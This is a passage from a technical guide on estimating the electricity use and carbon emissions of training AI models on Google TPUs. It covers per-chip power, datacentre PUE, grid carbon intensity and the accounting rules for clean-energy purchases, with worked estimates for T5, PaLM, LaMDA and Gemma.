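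For TPU v3, Patterson and colleagues give both speed and system power for four training runs:

| Model | Trillion operations per second per chip | System power per chip (W) | Joules per trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 34.4 | 245 | 7.1 |
| Meena | 42.3 | 289 | 6.8 |
| T5 | 45.6 | 310 | 6.8 |
| GShard, a translation model | 48.0 | 288 | 6.0 |

The fastest run was 40% faster than the slowest, but the energy per operation, which is power divided by speed, varied by only 19%. Slower runs took longer to do the same work, but most drew less power. An estimate that derives chip-hours from an assumed utilisation should therefore use a lower power value for a slow run and a higher one for a fast run, so that errors in time and power partly cancel.

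The fleet means are also becoming outdated. Huang and Patterson report that average TPU v5e utilisation rose by 72% between October 2024 and January 2026. Busier machines draw more power, so the v5e mean is probably above 1,171 watts by now, but Huang and Patterson did not publish a new wattage.

### Ironwood

For Ironwood, Google has published several ratios and one round figure for the power of a whole pod. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) describes a pod of 9,216 chips "spanning nearly 10 MW", which works out to at most 1,085 watts per chip. XPU.pub, a website about processors, concluded that each chip needs about a kilowatt, but it did the same division, so its figure is not independent evidence.

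Google does not specify what the 10 megawatts covers. It is probably the power that a datacentre must be able to supply to a pod, with or without the hosts, and not the pod's average draw. Patel and colleagues describe an order by the AI company Anthropic as about a million Ironwood chips and more than a gigawatt. That figure is also a capacity, and it also works out at just over a kilowatt per chip.

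Another of Google's claims, that Ironwood is "nearly 30x" as power-efficient as TPU v2, gives an estimate of Ironwood's design power. Google defines power efficiency as peak 8-bit speed per watt of design power. TPU v2 has a peak of 46 trillion operations per second and a design power of 280 watts, or 0.164 trillion operations per second per watt. Thirty times that is 4.9 trillion. Ironwood's 8-bit peak is 4,614 trillion operations per second, so its design power would be about 940 watts, or 1,000 watts if "nearly 30" means 28. This assumes that TPU v2 is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

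The carbon figures from Huang and Patterson allow an estimate of Ironwood's average power, which neither number gives. In January 2026, the average Ironwood chip in Google's fleet performed about five times as many operations as the average v5p chip in the same time. Emissions from electricity, counted by the local grid mix, were 195 grams per exaFLOP for Ironwood and 712 for v5p. If both figures use the same carbon intensity, Ironwood used 27.4% as much energy per operation as v5p. At five times as many operations, it would draw about 1.37 times as much power. With v5p at 544 watts, that is about 745 watts per Ironwood chip, including its share of the host.

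This estimate has two main weaknesses. Google rounded the factor of five, so the actual value could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5, which gives 670 to 820 watts. The 544-watt figure for v5p also dates from 2024, and if v5p machines have become busier since then, the Ironwood figure should be higher too. The estimate is still compatible with the pod's 10 megawatts. A training job that drew 45% more than the fleet mean, as the fine-tuning job on v6e did, would need about 1,080 watts per chip, almost exactly what the pod's figure allows.

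### The eighth generation

Google announced TPU 8t and TPU 8i in April 2026. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more versions in November. Estimators seem to have only ratios to work with for all four chips. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Google's claim that 8t and 8i deliver twice Ironwood's performance per watt. Google Cloud says 8i Max has double the compute of 8i and fits twice the silicon into the same rack space.

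Such ratios are not enough to calculate a chip's wattage. A chip with twice the performance per watt could do the same work on half the power, or three times the work on 1.5 times the power. Doubling the silicon in a rack probably raises the rack's power draw, but by an unknown amount.

Google's comparison may also depend on the number format. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) points out that TPU 8i can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot. If Google compared 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed, much of the gain would come from the shorter numbers and would not apply to a model that uses longer ones. Until Google publishes measurements, a reasonable stopgap is to assume that the new chips use 50% to 100% of Ironwood's energy per operation.

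### Choosing a value

The best figure is the average power measured during the run, if the developers published it. Otherwise, the estimate should start from the system power per chip for the TPU version used. The averages for v2 and v3 come from training runs, so they need no adjustment. The individual runs behind the v3 average range from 13% below it to 10% above it.

For later versions, a training estimate should use 1.25 times the fleet mean, plus or minus about 20%. That range, from the fleet mean to 1.5 times the mean, covers the v4 benchmarks and all four measurements of the two training jobs. Adding the host's 128 watts per chip to the benchmarks' 197 and 206 watts gives 325 and 334 watts, which are 11% and 14% above the v4 fleet mean.

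| TPU version | Watts per chip for a training run | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| v2 | 221 | 10% |
| v3 | 283 | 15% |
| v4 | 365 | 20% |
| v5e | 183 | 20% |
| v5p | 680 | 20% |
| v6e | 340 | 20% |
| Ironwood | 930 | 30% |

The error margins are judgements based on a handful of measurements, not statistical intervals. For serving, the unadjusted fleet mean is more suitable because machines must stay ready between busy periods. It is applied to all the hours a machine is assigned to the model, with an error of perhaps 30%.

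If only the chip's design power is available, 70% of it is a reasonable estimate of system power. The actual ratio was 79% for TPU v2 and 63% for TPU v3. An estimate of 70% would be too low for GPUs, whose system power can exceed the chip's design power.

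## Datacentre overhead and the carbon content of electricity

The remaining factors in the basic formula are PUE and carbon intensity. Google's PUE is low, steady and easy to look up, so it causes little error. Carbon intensity can change the emissions estimate more than tenfold, partly because grids differ and partly because people disagree about whether to credit a company for the clean energy it buys.

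### What PUE measures

PUE, a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers, varies by season and site. At Google's campus in Storey County, Nevada, PUE was 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third, which includes the hottest months. An operator could therefore understate its overhead by reporting only its best building in winter. According to *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, Google meters its whole fleet throughout the year, includes every source of overhead and reports an average over the previous 12 months.

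Google's average PUE is now 1.09, and has been 1.09 or 1.10 since 2022. Google puts the industry average at 1.56, and Patterson and colleagues give 1.59 for US datacentres in 2020. At a PUE of 1.56, the same TPU machines would need about 43% more electricity than in one of Google's datacentres.

In 2026, the 12-month average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of Google's campuses ranges from 1.04 at Lancaster, Ohio, to 1.15 at Storey County, so using the fleet average for an unknown campus causes an error of about 5% at most. The error can be larger for a new site. Google's first quarterly PUE figures for London and for Mesa, Arizona, were 1.26 and 1.22, and the fleet average excludes a site until it reaches stable operation.

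PUE does not measure how well the computers use the electricity they receive. An idle server's electricity still counts as computing energy, so it does not raise PUE. Patterson and colleagues estimate that cloud datacentres are roughly twice as energy-efficient as a typical company's own datacentre for reasons other than PUE, such as busier servers. An estimate for TPUs has to account for idle time in the chip-hours and the power per chip.

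Saving energy inside the servers can make PUE worse. If servers receive 100 kWh, of which their internal fans use 5, and the building adds 9 kWh of overhead, PUE is 1.09. Removing the fans cuts total consumption from 109 to 104 kWh but raises PUE to 1.095, because the same 9 kWh of overhead is now divided by 95 kWh of server energy instead of 100.

PUE also excludes the water that many sites evaporate for cooling and the electricity lost in transmission to the site. Applying a campus's average PUE to a single model gives an approximation, because the average covers storage and ordinary servers as well as TPUs.

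### Grid averages and the extra megawatt-hour

The simplest measure of carbon intensity is a grid's yearly average, calculated by dividing the emissions of all its power stations by the electricity they generate. Google Cloud publishes this figure for each of its regions, using data from Electricity Maps, a company that tracks the sources of grid power.

A yearly average can be wrong for a particular job because the mix of power stations changes through the day. If a grid emits 200 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour during eight sunny hours and 500 g during the other 16, its average is 400 g. Using that average would double the estimated emissions of a job that runs only in the sunny hours, and a job that runs only in the other hours would emit a quarter more than estimated. Large training runs go on day and night for weeks, so the daily swings largely cancel out. Patterson and colleagues consider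 a monthly average close enough for training. The time of day matters somewhat more for serving, because people send most of their prompts when they are awake.

The emissions a job adds can differ from an estimate based on the grid's average carbon intensity. Suppose a grid gets 60% of its electricity from wind and 40% from gas plants that emit 400 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Its average intensity is 160 g per kilowatt-hour. If the wind farms are already producing all they can, a gas plant has to burn more fuel to meet extra demand from a datacentre, so the *marginal* intensity, the emissions per extra kilowatt-hour, is 400 g. Over several years, lasting demand leads companies to build new power stations, and the added emissions then depend on how clean those stations are.

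Average intensity is suitable for dividing a grid's emissions among its users so that the shares add up to the total. Marginal intensity is better for decisions such as whether or when to run a job. The Green Web Foundation's *Cloud regions metadata*, a public dataset, has separate columns for the two measures. Google's published factors all use averages, as do most estimates for language models.

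Most emission factors also cover only what power stations emit as they run. Mining coal and extracting gas cause further emissions, as does generating the electricity lost in power lines. Companies report these emissions separately. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 718,000 tons for 2025, after crediting its clean-energy purchases.

### Three ways to count clean-energy purchases

Google signs long-term contracts with wind and solar farms, often on the same grids as its datacentres. The electricity from those farms mixes with other electricity on the grid, so no measurement can show how much of it reached a TPU. Accountants therefore have to assign it using one of three rules.

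*Location-based* accounting multiplies the energy by the average carbon intensity of the local grid and ignores all purchases.

*Market-based* accounting credits the company for the clean energy it has bought. The company usually shows this with tradable certificates, each recording that a plant has generated a megawatt-hour of clean electricity. Under today's rules, the purchases only have to match the company's consumption over a year and within a broad area. Schneider and colleagues note that the United States and Canada together count as one area and Europe as another, although both contain many separate grids. A solar farm in California can therefore offset the electricity used by a datacentre in South Carolina.

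*Hourly matched* accounting credits only clean energy that the company bought on the same grid and that was generated in the same hour as the consumption. Google calls this approach 24/7 carbon-free energy and aims to meet all its demand this way by 2030.

Schneider and colleagues give Google's location-based factor for 2023 as 366 g per kilowatt-hour. Purchases reduced it by 231 g, which leaves a market-based factor of 135 g. With hourly matching the factor was 212 g. A gram per kilowatt-hour is the same as a kilogram per megawatt-hour, so the factors also give the emissions from one megawatt-hour directly:

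| Method | 2023 (kg CO2e per MWh) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 345 | 347 (derived) |
| Hourly matched | 212 | about 200 (est.) | about 200 (est.) |
| Market-based | 135 | 94 | 65 (derived) |

In 2023, the carbon emissions attributed to each megawatt-hour used by the same machines were 366 kg under location-based accounting, 212 kg under hourly matching and 135 kg under market-based accounting. Hourly matching therefore gave Google two-thirds of the credit it received under market-based accounting. The remaining 77 kg of credit came from clean electricity generated on other grids or at other times.

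The derived values for 2025 come from company totals. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy that year as 15.15 million tons (location-based) and 2.82 million tons (market-based). Dividing these by Google's electricity use of 43.6 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) gives 347 and 65 g per kilowatt-hour. The totals include a little purchased heat and some refrigerant leaks, so the true factors for electricity are probably very slightly lower. Ernst & Young carried out a review, which involves much less checking than a full examination.

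The hourly estimates also rely on Google's figure for the share of its electricity that is carbon-free hour by hour, which counts clean plants already on the grid as well as Google's own purchases. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) gives 64% for 2023 and 66% for 2024, and ESG Dive reports that the share was nearly unchanged in 2025. If the other 36% caused all the emissions in 2023, the average of 212 g per kilowatt-hour implies that this part emitted about 590 g per kilowatt-hour (212 ÷ 0.36), which is plausible for a mixture of gas and coal. At the same rate, the remaining 34% in 2024 and 2025 gives an average of about 200 g per kilowatt-hour across all of Google's electricity.

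The market-based factor halved in two years, while the location-based factor fell by 5% and the hourly factor by perhaps 6%. Most of the improvement in Google's market-based figures therefore came from its purchases of clean electricity rather than from cleaner grids.

### Google's total electricity use

These factors apply to Google's total electricity use, which is growing fast. In *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, the climate writer Ketan Joshi (2026) reads Google's latest report as showing a rise from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, the largest in the company's history. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* gives 43.6 TWh for 2025, an increase of 39%. Datacentres used more than 42 TWh of the total. These figures are consistent with the accountants' review, which lists 44.05 TWh for all energy, including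 natural gas and vehicle fuel.

Whether Google's emissions rose or fell that year depends on the accounting method. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026), the company's chief sustainability officer, reports a 2% cut in operational emissions, which combine Google's direct emissions with market-based emissions from electricity. Since the location-based factor hardly changed, location-based emissions must have grown about as fast as electricity use, by more than a third.

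The company-wide market-based factor also conceals large differences between regions:

| Region, 2025 | Location-based (thousand tCO2e) | Market-based (thousand tCO2e) | Share left after purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11,669 | 784 | 7% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1,102 | 135 | 12% |
| Latin America | 131 | 14 | 11% |
| Asia Pacific | 2,247 | 1,883 | 84% |

Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of Google's location-based emissions but 67% of its market-based emissions, because clean energy is harder to buy there and certificates from other continents do not count. Applying the global figure of 65 g to a model trained in Taiwan would therefore be wrong even under market-based accounting.

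The table also shows how Google can report that it matches 100% of its electricity with renewable energy and still have 2.8 million tons of market-based emissions. Google calculates the match globally, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another. According to Ernst & Young, the calculation also includes the renewable electricity that local grids supply to everyone.

### How much the place matters

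Google Cloud's figures for the carbon content of electricity in 2025 range from 11 g per kilowatt-hour in Montréal to 641 g in Johannesburg. The table below combines some of these figures with the PUE of the nearest Google campus. The fourth column gives location-based emissions, including datacentre overhead, for each megawatt-hour that reaches the machines.

| Place | PUE, 2026 | Grid, 2025 (g/kWh) | kg CO2e per MWh at the machines | Google's carbon-free share, 2025 |
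|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 1.09 | 579 | 631 | 31% |
| Taiwan | 1.13 | 428 | 484 | 15% |
| Iowa | 1.11 | 432 | 480 | 88% |
| Georgia | 1.09 | 391 | 426 | 42% |
| Oregon | 1.10 | 98 | 108 | 83% |
| Finland | 1.10 | 30 | 33 | 98% |

Moving a job from South Carolina to Oregon would cut its location-based emissions by a factor of almost six, a much larger difference than any plausible error in PUE would make to the estimate.

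Location-based carbon figures are about the same for Iowa and Taiwan, but Google buys a great deal of wind power in Iowa and very little clean energy in Taiwan. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the grid supplying Google's Iowa datacentre emitted 478 g per kilowatt-hour in December 2020. The figure fell to 80 g when they matched Google's clean energy purchases to its consumption hour by hour. They attribute the lower figure to Iowa's strong night-time winds, which suit a datacentre that runs around the clock. The 80 g is an average for one month and would have been higher in a calmer month.

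A similar figure for 2025 should use the emissions of Iowa's fossil-fuelled plants alone, because they supplied the 12% of electricity that was not carbon-free. Iowa's 432 g is an average over clean and fossil-fuelled plants, so it should first be divided by the share of the grid's electricity that comes from fossil fuels. If that share is 60%, which is only an assumption, fossil power there emits 720 g per kilowatt-hour, and 12% of that is 86 g. Skipping the division gives 12% of 432 g, or 52 g, which is too low. Google's totals for 2023 show how large the error can be. Without the division, they give 36% of 366 g, or 132 g, while the published factor is 212 g.

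In Taiwan, clean energy purchases make little difference, so the hourly matched figure should be close to the grid's full 428 g. If two training runs, one in each place, had almost identical location-based emissions, their emissions under hourly matching would differ about fivefold.

Google Cloud's table does not list Oklahoma, where Google has a large campus with a PUE of 1.11, but it labels two regions as Iowa. The second, us-central2, has a grid intensity of 417 g and a carbon-free share of 84%. Regions on the same grid normally have identical intensities in this table, as Frankfurt and Berlin do, but the two Iowa regions differ. This suggests that us-central2 is probably somewhere else, and Oklahoma is a likely candidate. The two Iowa rows are so similar that the uncertainty barely affects an estimate.

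The carbon content of electricity also varies by year. Taiwan's grid emitted 541 g per kilowatt-hour in 2019, according to the Green Web Foundation's dataset, and 428 g in 2025. Applying the current figure to a model from 2019 would understate its emissions by a fifth. Georgia's grid changed less, from 415 g in December 2019 to 391 g.

### When the region is unknown

Developers often name the chips they used but not the datacentre. For a model trained on Google's TPUs, a PUE of 1.09 is a safe assumption, and Google's company-wide location-based emission factor, about 350 g per kilowatt-hour for recent years, is a sensible central value. Knowing only that a run took place in the United States hardly changes the estimate, because the 11 US regions in Google Cloud's table have a simple average of 362 g.

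Nine of the 11 US regions lie between 299 and 579 g, but two are much lower, Los Angeles at 150 g and Oregon at 98 g. A reasonable estimate for an unknown US region is therefore 350 g, with a range of 100 to 580 g. Google Cloud offers each TPU version in only some of its regions, which can narrow the range for an outside customer's model, but Google may train its own models elsewhere. If a run used several datacentres, the estimate should use the average of their carbon factors, weighted by the energy used at each.

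For hardware outside Google's datacentres, Patterson and colleagues recommend using national averages. They give a PUE of 1.59 and a grid average of 429 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for the United States in 2020. Estimates for later years should use a more recent grid average.

When the region is unknown, the other two methods use the company-wide factors for 2025, which are about 200 g with hourly matching and 65 g with market-based accounting. Both are weaker guesses than the location-based one because Google's purchases differ between regions even more than the grids do.

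### The dispute over clean-energy credits

People disagree about whether to match renewable energy purchases to electricity use annually or hourly, and the choice can change the emissions reported. For example, a datacentre might use 1 MWh every hour, or 24 MWh a day, and its owner might contract with a solar farm that generates 3 MWh an hour for eight hours, also 24 MWh a day. With annual matching, the datacentre has no emissions from electricity. With hourly matching, the solar power covers only the datacentre's use during those eight hours. The other 16 MWh comes from the grid, which at 400 kg of emissions per MWh adds up to 6.4 tonnes a day.

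The case for annual matching depends on the other 16 MWh, the midday surplus that flows to other customers. If it displaces gas power that would have emitted 400 kg per megawatt-hour, it avoids 6.4 tons, and zero is a fair net result. If the grid already has plenty of solar power at midday, the surplus displaces very little. The case also fails if somebody would have built the solar farm without the contract. A yearly total of certificates doesn't show the marginal emissions at each hour or whether the purchase added new generation.

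Google's main argument for buying clean electricity is that it causes new plants to be built. It buys from new projects under long-term contracts, which help developers finance them. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Most of that capacity is not yet producing electricity. Google also publishes its hourly share of clean electricity, although the rules don't require it and the figure is much lower than its 100% annual match. To keep that share near 66% while its electricity use grew by 39%, Google needed a large increase in clean supply in the places and at the times it used electricity.

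Google has also begun to buy *granular certificates*, which record the hour and place of generation so that a buyer can match them to its consumption (S&P Global, 2026). Google presents them as a way to support a more reliable grid (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

Joshi objects that grids have to generate more power to meet Google's new demand, and that some of that extra power comes from coal and gas. He argues that the company's consumption is growing much faster than the grids are getting cleaner and that its announcements of clean-energy deals omit details needed to judge them. Google concedes part of this in a report he quotes, which says that its AI build-out is "currently accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing". Schneider and colleagues, who all work at Google, also acknowledge that market-based accounting may credit electricity that could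 never have reached the datacentre, and cite research that found hourly matching more effective.

Clean electricity can also be counted twice. When one company claims a wind farm's output, everybody else on that grid should use a *residual mix*, the average of the electricity nobody has claimed. According to Ernst & Young's report, comprehensive residual-mix figures exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, Alphabet uses ordinary grid averages for the electricity it has not covered with purchases, so two companies may count the same clean megawatt-hour.

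Location-based figures are the most useful for comparing models or chips because they do not change when a company signs a new electricity contract. Google also buys renewable electricity for the company as a whole rather than for individual training runs. It is reasonable to report an hourly matched figure as well, for readers who want to credit those purchases. Market-based figures are needed mainly for comparison with Google's own, and an estimate should never compare a market-based figure for one model with a location-based figure for another.

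### The revision of the rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes the most widely used standards for corporate emissions, has required companies to report both location-based and market-based figures since 2015. It is now rewriting its rules for purchased electricity, known as *scope 2*. Its draft kept both methods but tightened the market-based one. Large organisations would have to match their clean electricity purchases to their consumption hour by hour, and buy from sources that could plausibly supply them. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, and a clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

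The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for hourly matching, especially among companies and industry groups. The delivery requirement also had little support from companies, but more from academics, governments and campaign groups. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the results mostly reflect the views of organisations that would have to comply or would advise those that do.

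Opponents argued that market-based figures are meant to reflect the electricity a company buys, which need not be physically linked to the electricity it uses. They also feared that strict rules would raise costs and drive voluntary buyers away, leaving less money for clean energy. Supporters replied that purchases must match consumption in time and place for demand to finance new plants where they are needed. Some also wanted to allow claims only for newer plants, which would address claims based on solar farms that would have been built anyway.

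The Protocol's standards board has not chosen between these views. At a meeting in July 2026, recorded in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a large majority favoured developing two market-based measures, each supporting different public claims. One would require matching by hour and place and some evidence of new supply, while the other would keep annual matching with broad or no geographic limits. The board did not decide whether companies would have to report both.

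The Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans to hold another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final rule in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, will act sooner by requiring major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour.

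## A full training estimate, worked and checked

Google's T5 is a good first example because Patterson and colleagues published both the result and every factor in the basic formula. Google trained the model at its Taiwan datacentre in September 2019.

### T5, line by line

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 512 TPU v3 chips × 480 hours | 245,760 chip-hours |
| Energy at the machines | × 310 watts ÷ 1,000,000 | 76.2 MWh |
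| Energy with datacentre overhead | × PUE of 1.12 | 85.3 MWh |
| Emissions | × 0.545 tCO2e per MWh | 46.5 tCO2e |

Patterson and colleagues report 85.7 MWh and 46.7 tCO2e, which is 0.4% more than this estimate. The difference comes from rounding the training time to 20 days. Dividing their count of operations by their measured speed gives about 246,700 chip-hours, and using that number in the formula reproduces both of their results.

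The calculation works equally well in core-hours: 491,520 core-hours at 155 watts per core also come to 76.2 MWh at the machines.

This agreement only tests the arithmetic, because the inputs and the result come from the same paper. The Green Web Foundation's figure of 541 g per kWh for Taiwan in 2019 gives the carbon intensity some outside support, and would make the total 46.2 tCO2e. The power figure comes from Google alone. Without it, an outsider would use the TPU v3 average of 283 watts and get 77.9 MWh and 42.5 tCO2e, about 9% too low.

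For T5, location-based and hourly matched accounting give the same total, because Google's clean-energy purchases did not lower the figure for Taiwan at the time. The total is about a quarter of what a passenger jet emits on a round trip between San Francisco and New York.

### A small model

In 2020 Google released the COVID-19 Research Explorer, a tool for searching scientific articles about the disease. It runs on a version of BERT adapted to biomedical text. Patterson and colleagues report that training this model took six days on 64 TPU v3 chips in Oklahoma, used about 2.8 MWh and emitted 0.13 tCO2e. They do not list the power or the PUE for this run, so the run is a fairer test of the method than T5.

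The chip time is 64 × 144, or 9,216 chip-hours. The average power for TPU v3 is 283 watts, and *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gives a PUE of 1.08 for the Oklahoma datacentre. Multiplying these three numbers gives 2.82 MWh, which matches the published figure.

Dividing 0.13 tons by 2.8 MWh gives a carbon intensity of about 46 g per kilowatt-hour. This hourly matched figure is low because Google buys a lot of wind power in Oklahoma. The 2025 grid average was 417 g for the Google Cloud region that is probably the Oklahoma one. At that intensity, the run would have emitted about 1.2 tons, nine times as much. T5 used 31 times as much energy as the search model, but its published emissions are about 360 times as high.

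### PaLM

Google introduced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, quotes the inputs for a training estimate from PaLM's paper. Google used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, and measured a system power of 378.5 watts per chip. The hours include some downtime and repeated steps, which belong in an energy estimate.

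| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6,144 chips × 1,200 hours | 7,372,800 chip-hours |
| Second stage | 3,072 chips × 336 hours | 1,032,192 chip-hours |
| Energy at the machines | 8,404,992 chip-hours × 378.5 watts | 3,181 MWh |
| Energy with datacentre overhead | × PUE of 1.08 | 3,436 MWh |
| Emissions, hourly matched | × 0.074 tCO2e per MWh | 254 tCO2e |

The last two factors are for Oklahoma, where Google keeps all of the TPU v4 chips in its cloud. The PUE is the one So and colleagues used, and the carbon intensity is the one in Google's TPU v4 paper.

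Published totals for PaLM's emissions differ. *Astronomia ex machina* gives about 270 tons. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), a study that used chips in the same datacentre, gives 240.5 tons. Both cite PaLM's paper, possibly different versions of it. The 254 tons calculated here is about 6% below the first total and 6% above the second. For the same energy use, the two published totals correspond to carbon intensities of 79 and 70 g per kilowatt-hour, so a small difference in carbon intensity would explain the disagreement.

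PaLM's measured power also provides a check on the 365 watts suggested earlier for training runs on TPU v4. That value is 4% below PaLM's measured power and 6% above the 343 watts that So and colleagues measured for another training job. Using the v4 fleet mean of 292 watts would have made the estimate of PaLM's energy 23% too low.

Location-based emissions would be much higher than either published total, at about 1,400 tons (3,436 MWh at 417 g per kilowatt-hour). According to So and colleagues, the hourly figures Google used at the time rely on *life-cycle* factors, which also include emissions from building power stations and supplying their fuel. Even wind power therefore has a small carbon content in these calculations.

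### Other Google models

The table below compares T5 and PaLM with four other models. The figures for LaMDA, a chatbot model, come from *LaMDA* (2022), and those for Meena, GShard and Switch Transformer come from Patterson and colleagues. Estimates from the previous paragraphs are marked "est."

| Model | Place | Chip-hours | Watts per chip | PUE | Energy (MWh) | Location-based (tCO2e) | Hourly matched (tCO2e) |
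|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Taiwan | 246,000 | 310 | 1.12 | 85.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Meena | Georgia | 737,000 | 289 | 1.09 | 232 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| GShard | North Carolina | 76,000 | 288 | 1.09 | 24.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | Georgia | 664,000 | 245 | 1.10 | 179 | 72.2 | 59.1 |
| LaMDA | – | 1,418,000 | 289 | 1.10 | 451 | – | 25.2 |
| PaLM | Oklahoma | 8,405,000 | 378.5 | 1.08 | 3,436 (est.) | 1,400 (est.) | 240 to 270 |

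Multiplying the factors in each row reproduces the published energy to within 1%. The published emissions follow energy use only loosely. LaMDA used almost twice as much energy as Meena but has about a quarter of its emissions, because LaMDA's developers applied a carbon intensity of 0.056 kg per kilowatt-hour. They call this "our energy mix", but it is close to the hourly matched figure for Oklahoma and far below any ordinary US grid average. They calculate that LaMDA's footprint is 21 times smaller than GPT-3's. Lower energy use accounts for less than a factor of three. The rest comes from comparing this low carbon intensity with the US grid average that Patterson and colleagues used for GPT-3.

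LaMDA's energy figure is probably too low as well. Its developers used Meena's figure of 289 watts per chip instead of measuring the power of their own chips. LaMDA ran at 56.5% of the TPU v3's peak speed, compared with 34% for Meena, and busier chips usually draw more power. At 340 watts per chip, for example, LaMDA's energy would be 530 MWh instead of 451.

### Scaling from a published total

Some developers skip most of the formula and scale another model's total. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) did this for T0, a model built on T5. It estimated that its training amounted to 25% of T5's, in a datacentre whose electricity was 24% less carbon-intensive. Multiplying T5's 46.7 tons by 0.25 and 0.76 gives 8.9 tons.

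Their chip time allows a separate check. They trained for about 270 hours on a v3-512 slice, which has 512 cores and therefore 256 chips. That is 69,120 chip-hours, or 28% of T5's, which raises the estimate to about 10 tons. Misreading v3-512 as 512 chips would double that to about 20 tons.

The study that quotes 240.5 tons for PaLM used the same shortcut. Its experiments took 832,896 chip-hours, about a tenth of PaLM's, which gave an estimate of 23.8 tons. The higher PaLM total would have given 26.8 tons. The study reports that its emissions were about half of T5's, but its experiments used about 340 MWh, four times as much energy as T5. The difference again comes from using Oklahoma's hourly matched figure for the experiments and Taiwan's grid for T5.

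Scaling is quick, and it is reasonable when the chips, the kind of work and the accounting method are the same. Any error in the original total carries over to the new one.

### Gemma

Google published emissions totals for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, based on metered energy, but left out the inputs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team estimates in *Gemma* (2024) that pretraining the first two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, emitted about 131 tCO2e. The team matched hourly energy readings from the TPU datacentres with hourly carbon data for the same places. Unlike a calculation from averages, this captures changes in power use during the run and in the grid's carbon intensity during the day. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives 1,247.61 tCO2e for three second-generation models, calculated the same way.

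Outsiders cannot repeat either calculation because the team reports the emissions and the type and number of chips for each model, but not the training times, energy totals, locations or carbon intensities. When Morrison and colleagues compared the footprints of several developers' models, they had to leave Gemma's energy entry blank. Their table also attributes the 131 tons to models of "2B & 9B", although the 9-billion-parameter model belongs to Gemma's second generation.

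The measurement boundary is unclear too. The team scaled up the energy readings to cover the extra energy needed "to create and maintain the data center". "Maintain" could refer only to the overhead measured by PUE, but "create" suggests that the figure includes some energy for construction. Both papers add that Google's datacentres are carbon neutral, a claim that relies on clean-energy purchases and offsets. The totals evidently do not subtract all of these, or they would be zero, but they may still include credit for clean energy bought on the same grid in the same hour.

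A rough estimate can test whether the totals are plausible. The team publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, so training compute can be estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The estimates below assume that the chips ran at 40% of peak speed and drew the power suggested earlier for training on each TPU version, and that the data centers had a PUE of 1.09. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the chip types used for the third generation.

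| Generation | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Chips | Operations | Estimated energy (MWh) | Published tCO2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2, 7 | 3, 6 | v5e for both | 3.5 × 10^23 | 250 | 131 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 2, 8, 13 | v5e, v4, v5p | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,850 | 1,248 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 2, 4, 12, 14 | v5e, v5e, v4, v5p | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3,470 | see below |

Dividing the published emissions by the estimated energy gives 0.53 kg per kilowatt-hour for the first generation of Gemma and 0.44 for the second. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the ranges are 0.40 to 0.66 and 0.33 to 0.55. These values are typical of a grid average. Hourly matched values for Oklahoma, at 0.05 to 0.08, would fit only if training had used at least five times as much energy as estimated. The Gemma totals therefore look more like location-based figures than PaLM's does, although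 a wide measurement boundary or a less clean datacentre could produce the same numbers. Although the published emissions are 1,248 tons for Gemma 2 and 270 for PaLM, Gemma 2 probably did not use more energy than PaLM, which used about 3,400 MWh.

By the same approach, Gemma 3's 3,470 MWh would mean about 1,500 tons of emissions at Gemma 2's rate of 0.44 kg per kilowatt-hour, or about 1,200 tons at Google's recent company-wide average of about 0.35.

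These estimates leave out a large amount of computation for models trained by *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one. The team trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models and all the Gemma 3 models this way. Getting those predictions requires running the larger model on the training text, and the rule of six operations doesn't count that work. An estimate for Gemma 4, the newest generation, would also need the number of active parameters in its mixture-of-experts models.

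### A misplaced decimal point in the Primer paper

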